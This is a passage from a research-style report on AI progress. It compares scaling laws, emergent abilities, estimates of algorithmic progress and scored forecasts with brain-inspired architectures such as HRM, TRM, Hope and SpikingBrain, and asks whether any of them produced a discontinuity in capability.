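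This is a good defence of the research, but it does little to defend IARPA's forecast, because the agency had asked for better machine learning, set tests for it, and predicted major breakthroughs. John Ngai, who directs the NIH BRAIN Initiative, the US government's main brain research programme, defends the original goal more directly. In the initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, he writes that the answer to whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns is now "closer to 'yes'". His evidence is mostly about neuroscience, though, and he expects the benefits for AI to come later.

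Drawing on a 2025 workshop, Bennington, Berry and colleagues (2026) identified in *NeuroAI and Beyond* three weaknesses in current AI that brain research could still help solve: it handles the physical world poorly, its learning produces brittle systems, and it uses too much energy and data. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that much greater efficiency is possible but not how to achieve it. Numenta and Vicarious both found efficiency gains, but these did not change what the leading systems could do.

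The projects' defenders can also argue that it is too early to call MICrONS a failure. If its wiring map, released in 2021, took as long to prove useful as the discovery of complex cells did, it would lead to a working program in 2039 and a large gain in 2071. But that discovery is one of the few findings that did prove useful, and most findings may never do so. The wait between a working program and a large gain could also be much shorter now, because a laboratory that extracted a useful algorithm from the mouse map could test it on a large scale almost immediately.

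## What scaling delivered, and how much of it was foreseen, 2017 to 2026

While the MICrONS teams were mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, language models went from translating sentences to solving open problems in mathematics. Much of that progress came from scaling, which means giving a known method more computation, data and parameters (the weights that a network learns). Scaling needs the same two checks as the methods taken from brain research, and the two often give different answers: whether progress broke from its earlier trend, and whether anyone predicted it.

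### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured such curves for transformers in 2020 and called them scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the usual formula in 2022, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, write as

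L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. Researchers find the constants by training many small models.

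Hoffmann's team got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had learned from 300 billion tokens. For a similar amount of computation, DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on nearly five times as much text. The formula predicts which is better:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of finite size | Cost of finite data | Predicted loss |
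|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

The team then trained Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, it scored 67.5 per cent to Gopher's 60. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, but with their corrected constants the formula still predicted a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.97) than for Gopher (2.00).

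OpenAI made a longer-range prediction for GPT-4, released in 2023. Soon after training began, the company accurately forecast the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Loss is therefore one measure of progress that engineers can predict, but they can't work out which exams a model will pass from the difference between a loss of 1.99 and one of 1.94.

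### The bitter lesson

The "bitter lesson" that Patel cited comes from Richard Sutton's short 2019 essay of that title. Sutton argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but then progress stalls, and eventually somebody overtakes them with a general method that can use more computation. He named two such methods, search and learning.

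Sutton's examples came from chess, Go, speech and vision. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He argued that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to design for the amount they have now.

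Language models fit this pattern well. In a 2018 lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), Geoffrey Hinton said that a system works much better if people put no linguistic knowledge into it and let it acquire its own.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people had designed convolutional networks to tolerate shifts in position, and that a network would need far more computation to learn this tolerance. AlexNet supports Brooks, since its first layer fit into memory only because of weight sharing. But the vision transformer worked without most of that design once it had 300 million training images, which supports Sutton. Built-in knowledge seems most useful when data and computation are scarce.

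Sutton objected to building what people think they know about thinking into AI systems. A learning rule taken from the brain would be a general method of the kind he recommends, and his own best-known algorithm was partly inspired by conditioning experiments. His essay is a stronger argument against copying what a brain has learned, such as its edge detectors, than against copying how it learns.

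### Emergent abilities and the reply

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and said nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one of their cases, modular arithmetic. Models seemed incapable of it until training passed about 10²² operations, and then accuracy began to climb.

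Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of measure often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model earns credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each digit right independently with the same probability, the scores are:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
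| 97% | 74% |

When a test scores answers as all-or-nothing, a model's score can stay near zero and then shoot up even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Schaeffer's team rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by counting wrong symbols, and the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on one large benchmark appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing.

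This explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that performance on modular arithmetic and some translation tasks still jumps under other measures. It also questions the statistic that Schaeffer's team used to detect emergence, which divides the total gain by the typical step. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get only 8.5, too low to count as emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

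Two teams checked their results with continuous measures, and the sharp differences remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the probability models gave to the correct answer on two sets of exam questions began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting weights. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models fell into two clusters, even when the score was a continuous measure of error. A laboratory that trains only one model at each size could mistake a difference caused by the starting weights for an effect of scale.

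A model can learn individual skills abruptly while its overall loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a hypothesis in which a model learns many separate skills, each quite suddenly, and the overall loss averages over them, so thousands of small steps at different times add up to a smooth curve.

Forecasting an individual jump in capability is still hard. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably, and notes that better measures reduce the irregularity without removing it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, had more success with 30 small transformers by watching for a simple component that forms before "induction", the ability to continue a repeated pattern. The time at which this component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in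 which the models acquired induction, typically about 15 per cent of the training run in advance. The method requires knowing the precursor, and nobody has a list of precursors for the abilities that worry forecasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

An emergent ability is also not necessarily a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Wei's curves plot scores against model size rather than time, and they leave out other kinds of program, even though a pocket calculator could already do modular arithmetic.

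### How much came from better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a model needs to reach a given score. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted an extended scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

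At this rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be 22,000-fold. The computation used in training grew about a million-fold over the same period. Using a second method, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scale and the rest to algorithms.

Other estimates broadly agree on the speed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months. But the estimates are less reliable than their agreement suggests. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts a criticism that his 2024 figure could be up to nine times too high, because it assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. His best guess is now a tenfold gain per year, including the later stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.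 He also suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the total. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and found that most gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold advantage.

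The missing gains appeared when the researchers varied the amount of computation. The transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's as both grew, so its advantage widened from about 77-fold at the computation levels of 2017 to, by extrapolation, 352-fold at those of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers made up 72 per cent of the gains the researchers could account for. Much of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data, the change that produced Chinchilla.

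Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has come more in jumps than the smooth estimates imply. Their evidence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure requires extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. They also concede that more careful tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

### Was the transformer a jump?

The transformer's attention mechanism came from machine translation, not from neuroscience, but the transformer's results show how large a jump a new design can produce. Its designers first tested it on translation. On a standard English-to-German test, the best published BLEU score rose from 23.0 in August 2015 to 26.3 in September 2016, both from combinations of several networks. At that pace, the best score would have reached about 28.6 by June 2017, when the transformer scored 28.4 with a single network. Compared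 with earlier single networks, it was roughly four months ahead of trend. Each trend is based on only two points, but neither shows any sign of a large break.

The gain in efficiency was bigger. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put it at 7.2-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7, while Gundlach's team put it at 77-fold for 2017. Converting these into years means choosing a trend to compare them with:

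| Earlier trend | Time to double | 7.2-fold gain | 77-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation spent on training | 6 months | 1.4 years | 3.1 years |
| All algorithmic progress, by the 2024 estimate | 8.4 months | 2.0 years | 4.4 years |
| Algorithmic progress other than the transformer, by Gundlach's count | 3.4 years | 9.6 years | 21 years |

By the measure in the bottom row, the transformer was a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard if the larger estimate is right. That row covers only algorithms, and it is rough because many of the other improvements came after 2017. The top row is closer to what a user of AI would have noticed, because a laboratory without the transformer could have reached the same loss by waiting for a bigger training budget. On that measure, switching to the transformer put a laboratory one to three years ahead, which is about the same as AlexNet's lead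 at the low end of its range.

The rest of the gain arrived gradually, as laboratories scaled the design up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even a sudden improvement in algorithms might not raise capability until somebody has enough computation to use it. That would make a jump more gradual, but the need for scale could also hide one. Gundlach's team point out that a method with large benefits at scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers could overlook it for years.

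### The faster trend after 2024

Models soon reach the maximum score on any one benchmark, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale by assuming that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. With steady progress in C, the score creeps up from zero, climbs quickly through the middle and flattens near 100.

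The best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This finding needs other evidence to support it, because the same procedure gave a false positive in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained no acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of its four measures. The best description was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared in late 2024, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts to write working code, showed no change. The other three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration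 may not extend to all tasks.

Epoch AI has estimated that the gain from reasoning models was about equal to the gain from using ten times more computation in initial training, which equals a year or two of growth in training budgets. This was another modest jump, accompanied by a lasting change in the pace of progress. Reinforcement learning has roots in the study of animals, but those roots were decades old by then, and no new finding about the brain prompted the change.

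### Forecasts scored against results

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
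| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, made the largest errors. AI experts did better. Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but had not expected a score of 97 per cent until 2030.

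The result he missed was only slightly ahead of the trend if progress follows an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, steady progress multiplies the odds of success (the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing) by a constant factor in each equal period. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the best models solved under 2 per cent of it, and by the end of 2025 they solved 40 per cent. Going from 2 to 40 per cent multiplies the odds by about 33 in 13 months. Another nine months at that pace gives a score of 88 per cent. The actual score of 94 per cent came about three months earlier than the curve predicts.

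Todd says he made much the same mistake. He had not appreciated that going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20. He had also hedged between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster one continued.

Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Because the same progress was faster than one group expected and slower than another did, forecasting errors can't substitute for a measured trend.

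### Claude Mythos and hacking

Claude Mythos Preview did depart slightly from the trend, and Epoch AI put it seven months ahead. That figure mostly covers writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead on the same index.

It is less clear whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws. Just after Anthropic gave selected companies access, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so Epoch AI could not separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more searching. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

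The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was not a trend break, given its size and the time since earlier models. He thought the real change was that developers could make models larger again. If he is right, Mythos was a surprise that came from scaling, and someone who knew Anthropic's plans might have predicted much of it.

### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

The largest forecasting failure was in mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one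 of the few people who had predicted anything like it.

Hundreds more results followed on October 6, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. That is progress on about 9 per cent of them. An earlier model that succeeded on one problem in a thousand would have produced four results from the same list, and few people would have noticed. The progress also seemed sudden partly because OpenAI published all the manuscripts on one day.

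The survey's median forecast was 28 years too late, but this does not make the result a 28-year discontinuity. Nobody had kept a yearly count of famous problems solved by machines, and the count had stood at zero, as it did for the first Xootr, so a broader measure is a better test. On one such measure, FrontierMath, results were about three months ahead of trend that September.

The top score on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities was 154 in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the recent pace as about 15 points a year, which implies a score of about 166 by mid-September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the leading model that month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 166. However, OpenAI wrote the October manuscripts with an unreleased model, which may have been further ahead.

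## Brain-inspired architectures tested against transformers, 2024 to 2026

Transformers learn from far more text than a person could ever read, and several groups have published designs that they say are inspired by the brain and need much less. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from a Singapore laboratory called Sapient Intelligence, drew the most attention, with millions of views on social media after its release in June 2025. It is also a useful case because other researchers soon tested its components to find out why it worked.

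### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took three principles from neuroscience in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Brain areas form a hierarchy, and the higher ones combine information over longer periods. The levels work at different speeds, seen as slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100). Feedback connections let the brain refine an answer repeatedly.

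HRM imitates these with two small transformers, a slow module H and a fast module L. Each keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates as it works:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps

Here x is the puzzle, and z_L and z_H are the two states. While H stays fixed, L can settle on a partial result. H then updates using that result, which gives L a new starting point. In the published experiments, L took two steps for each step of H, and one pass through the model contained two such rounds.

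An outer loop feeds both states back in for another pass, up to 16 times. During training, the algorithm updates the weights after every pass, and the network learns when to stop. Each module has four layers, so producing an answer can take 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers of processing, although the model stores only eight layers and 27 million parameters.

Wang and colleagues trained separate Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) networks on very hard Sudokus, on finding the shortest route through 30-by-30 mazes, and on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three examples. Each network learned from about 1,000 examples, with no earlier training on text. HRM solved 40.3 per cent of the first version of ARC-AGI, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The language models they compared it with solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

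The abstract says that HRM is nearly perfect at Sudoku and needs only 1,000 examples, but these results came from different networks. The nearly perfect network was trained on about 3.8 million puzzles. The network trained on 1,000 puzzles, each shuffled into 1,000 variants, solved 55 per cent.

HRM's link to neuroscience is loose inspiration. Wang and colleagues say that their modules don't correspond to particular brain rhythms. They do report a resemblance to the mouse cortex, based on a measure of how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

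participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance in one direction. The ratio is 4 when activity varies equally in four directions and 1 when it varies in only one. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for H and 30 for L. In an untrained HRM, it was about 41 for both modules, so the difference came from learning. In the mouse cortex, the ratio in higher areas is also about 2.25 times the ratio in lower areas. This similarity is a case of convergence. Wang and colleagues call the evidence correlational, and it doesn't show that the difference helps HRM solve puzzles.

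### ARC Prize's ablations

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM independently and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On puzzles not available online, HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation considered the first score impressive for such a small model and the second too low to count as progress.

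The check also found that HRM scored slightly lower than the language model o3-mini-high on hidden puzzles. HRM's apparent lead, 40.3 per cent to 34.5 per cent, came from comparing its score on public puzzles with o3-mini-high's score on hidden ones.

The foundation then varied one part of HRM at a time, using the public puzzles.

| Change to HRM | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace H and L with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
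| Train with one pass instead of two | Falls by 13 points |
| Train with one pass instead of eight | Halves |
| Leave out the 560 training puzzles that are not part of the test | Falls from 41 to 31 per cent |
| Use 30 variants of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Stays within 4 per cent of the best result |

Most of the gain therefore came from the outer loop, not from the hierarchy of slow and fast modules. Even the five-point difference may overstate what the hierarchy contributes, because ARC Prize didn't tune the replacement transformer and HRM used more computation. Later in 2025, Renee Ge, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio found that the fast module alone could match HRM at Sudoku. Poggio had worked on a brain-inspired design himself, the 2007 model of simple and complex cells.

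Engineers did not need neuroscience to find the outer loop or its stopping rule, since the Universal Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, already had similar versions of both. Sapient could still argue that its own loop came from the brain too, because Wang and colleagues linked the repeated corrections to brain rhythms that control when learning happens, and the stopping rule to psychologists' distinction between fast and slow thinking.

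ARC Prize also found that when HRM answers a puzzle, it receives an identification code instead of the puzzle's examples. It has to learn the rule for each code during training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training data. Its training includes the examples that accompany each test puzzle, which the rules allow.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) showed that HRM's biological arguments were unnecessary. Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, complained that these arguments made it hard to tell which parts of HRM helped, especially as Wang and colleagues had published no ablation table.

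Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) treats the slow state as the current answer and the fast state as working notes. A single two-layer network updates the notes six times, using the question, the answer and the previous notes. It then uses the notes to improve the answer, and the process repeats. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each system solved. The small networks were tested on the public ARC-AGI puzzles.

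| System | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4 | 0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| o3-mini-high | Not public | 0 | 0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | Not given | Not given | 66.7 | 16.0 |

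The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) beat the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on all four tests with about a quarter of the parameters, although no single version of TRM had the best score on every test. ARC Prize later tested TRM on its hidden puzzles and measured about 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

Her ablations on Sudoku show where the improvement came from. HRM traces errors back through only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues chose this shortcut partly to save memory and partly because the brain is unlikely to store a full history of its activity. TRM drops the shortcut and traces errors through a complete round of updates, which raised accuracy from 56.5 to 87.4 per cent. Using two separate networks instead of one lowered accuracy to 82.4 per cent.

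Other teams confirmed that the hierarchy was not essential. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared one shared module with two separate ones, with equal parameter counts. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting a simple cellular simulation. Their best model used a shared module with 13.6 million parameters and reached 59.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Most of its advantage came from changes that made training more stable.

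TRM also inherited HRM's dependence on codes. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), TRM solved no puzzles when the code was blank or random. Taking a vote among its answers to 1,000 versions of each puzzle added 10.75 percentage points to its first-attempt score.

### What a win on puzzles shows

These small networks never held the record on ARC-AGI. A prototype of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, six months before HRM. HRM's result looks more like a jump when compared only with other small networks trained from scratch. Earlier in 2025, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu had reached about 21 per cent with a method based on data compression, and HRM roughly doubled that, although one earlier result is not enough to establish a trend.

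The gap has widened since then. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. Both are general models that can write programs and answer questions about law or medicine. The foundation has introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's model and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's in spring 2026. HRM and TRM, which turn one grid into another, would have to be redesigned to play these games.

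Small networks are not necessarily cheaper per puzzle. HRM cost $1.48 for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle because it had to train on the test puzzles' examples. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest solved 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a puzzle. It combined a small language model with parts based on TRM, so the recursive design was useful as a component.

Language models' scores of zero on Sudoku and mazes make the small networks look more capable than they are. Wang and colleagues rated their Sudokus by counting how often an existing program, tdoku, had to guess before solving them, so conventional software could already solve every puzzle. A language model that can write and run code could use the same kind of program. HRM solved no Sudokus that machines couldn't already solve, but it learned the task from examples, which an ordinary transformer of the same size failed to do.

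That result is still useful because it shows that reusing a few layers many times can help a small network with problems that need a long search. But the network may not have learned a general skill. In one of Shakhvalieva and colleagues' experiments, a network recovered the missing operators in 99.6 per cent of sums when the totals were in the range it had trained on, but in 17.9 per cent when the totals were larger.

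There is also no evidence that these puzzle solvers improve steadily with size, as language models do. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made TRM worse, probably because it memorised its few training examples. Shakhvalieva and colleagues got no consistent gain from larger networks. These results give forecasters little reason to expect that giving such solvers more computation would produce a sudden advance.

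### HRM-Text and the move to language

Sapient's next model challenged the transformer more directly. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) described a language model with one billion parameters that took 46 hours and about $1,500 to train. It scored 60.7 per cent on the MMLU exam questions and 84.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These scores were competitive with those of open models that had two to seven billion parameters and had used 96 to 432 times as much computation.

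This saving would be a strong candidate for a discontinuity if the brain-inspired design had produced it, but the team had also changed the training. Their model was trained only on question-answer pairs, was trained to predict only the answers, and could use every word of a question when interpreting any other. The team also trained an ordinary transformer with these changes and the same amount of computation.

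| Version | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts questions and answers | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Transformer that predicts only answers | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| The same, with full view of the question | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM with both changes | 60.7% | 84.5% |

The switch to HRM accounted for 7.6 of the 20.2 points gained on MMLU and 9.5 of the 36.2 on GSM8K. These shares depend on the order of the changes, since the same switch under the original training added 3.1 points on MMLU and 17.8 on GSM8K. The architecture helped in both cases, but most of the saving in computation came from other changes. An ordinary transformer with Sapient's training scored 75.1 per cent on GSM8K, close to the 77.7 per cent of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which used about 160 times as much computation.

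The comparison with other companies' models also leaves out some of the computation behind HRM-Text. One of Sapient's data sources, OpenMathInstruct-2, contains problems and solutions that a 405-billion-parameter Llama model generated. HRM-Text could learn from little text partly because a much larger transformer had prepared some of it.

It is unclear whether the slow and fast modules matter more in language than in puzzles. Sapient found that a version with one shared module trained unstably at a billion parameters, but that version also went through fewer rounds of updates. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) tested a hierarchy with shared weights rather than separate modules like Sapient's. Scores rose by more than one point on three benchmarks and fell by more than one point on three others, with a large drop in advanced mathematics.

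Researchers have tested repeated layers in larger models without the biological rationale. *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) compared two models trained on about 100 billion tokens. The one that ran its middle layers twice had a lower average loss (1.784 against 1.810) despite having fewer parameters (11.9 billion against 14.5 billion), so it gave the correct next token a probability about 2.6 per cent higher on average. The hierarchical version has been tested only in small models. The largest in Sapient's paper has one billion parameters, and *Mimir* (2026), which follows the same design, has fewer than two billion.

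### Five other designs

Five other projects borrowed different findings from neuroscience. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, published the Continuous Thought Machine in May 2025. In September, the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced SpikingBrain and the company Pathway introduced Dragon Hatchling. Google researchers introduced Nested Learning in November, with a demonstration model called Hope. The Thousand Brains Project grew out of Numenta and became a separate non-profit in 2025. Numenta's earlier programs had improved efficiency more than capability.

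| Design | Borrowed finding | Compared with | Result | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Thought Machine | The timing of neurons' activity carries information | Older recurrent networks | Better at tracing routes through mazes | ImageNet photographs |
| Hope | The brain stores memories at several speeds | Transformer; Titans, an earlier Google design | Average of 57.2% on language tests, against 52.3% and 56.8% | 1.3 billion parameters |
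| SpikingBrain | Neurons communicate in brief pulses | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B | About 90% of its accuracy, with a much faster start on very long texts | 76 billion parameters |
| Dragon Hatchling | Neurons connect locally and strengthen links by Hebb's rule | Transformer of the GPT-2 type | About equal | 1 billion parameters |
| Thousand Brains Project's Monty | Each column of the cortex models whole objects | Vision transformer | Learned new objects without forgetting old ones, using far less computation | 77 household objects |

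Hope is the only one of the five with a clear lead over a transformer in general language tests. Its layers update at different rates, so some hold recent information while others change slowly. But Titans, which the same group had introduced about a year before Nested Learning, already had most of that lead, and Hope scored only 0.4 points higher. The transformer was also very small by 2025 standards, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would last in a model a hundred times larger.

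SpikingBrain is the only one of these architectures tested at a scale close to that of widely used language models. Its developers started with the trained weights of Qwen, a transformer, and changed how the model processes text. The smaller version began responding to a four-million-token text more than 100 times sooner than Qwen. The speedup came mainly from forms of attention that need less computation because they avoid comparing every word with every other, not from the pulses. Pulses could save energy on specialised chips, but the developers trained and ran the models on graphics processors.

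In Sakana's Continuous Thought Machine, each unit has its own small network for processing its recent inputs, and the model uses the synchrony between pairs of units to produce an answer. It classified about 72 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, while ResNet-152, the standard network that supplied its image features, can reach roughly 78 per cent on its own. Sakana did not present the model as an attempt to set a record. Llion Jones, one of its designers, also co-invented the transformer.

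Pathway's Dragon Hatchling also only matched a design from 2019, at sizes between 10 million and one billion parameters. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (September 2026), Lorica interviewed the company's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, about its plans for models that reason internally and keep learning from experience.

Monty explores an object with a simulated sensor and records which features it finds at which positions. It can add a new object without retraining on the old ones, which addresses a weakness of transformers. The vision transformer in the comparison lost much of what it had learned earlier. But recognising 77 objects is a small task, and the project has not yet shown that the approach can handle the variety of ordinary photographs.

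### New companies and the case for continuing

Investors have become more willing to fund such work. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that Flourish, which studies real neurons to build AI, raised $500 million, five times the budget of MICrONS, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Its backers include Jeff Bezos and Alphabet's venture fund, GV. Unconventional AI, founded by the chip entrepreneur Naveen Rao, raised $475 million in December 2025 to build computers that come closer to the brain's energy efficiency.

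Both companies emphasise power consumption. Flourish wants AI to run on about as much power as a laptop. If it succeeds, the first effect would be lower costs. The size of the investments is evidence of investors' hopes but doesn't show what the methods can do.

In *The brain as a blueprint*, the neuroscientist Etter (2025) makes a scientific case for continuing to use neuroscience in AI. He concedes that such attempts have a long history of failure and that backpropagation is still the best way to train networks, but he argues that the failures often reflect how little researchers understand about the brain's computations. HRM partly fits this explanation. Its designers borrowed the general idea that brain areas work at different speeds, but they could not learn from neuroscience what each area computes or how it learns. Etter's explanation could be applied to almost any failure, however,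 so it is a better reason to keep studying the brain than to expect the next borrowed design to beat a transformer.

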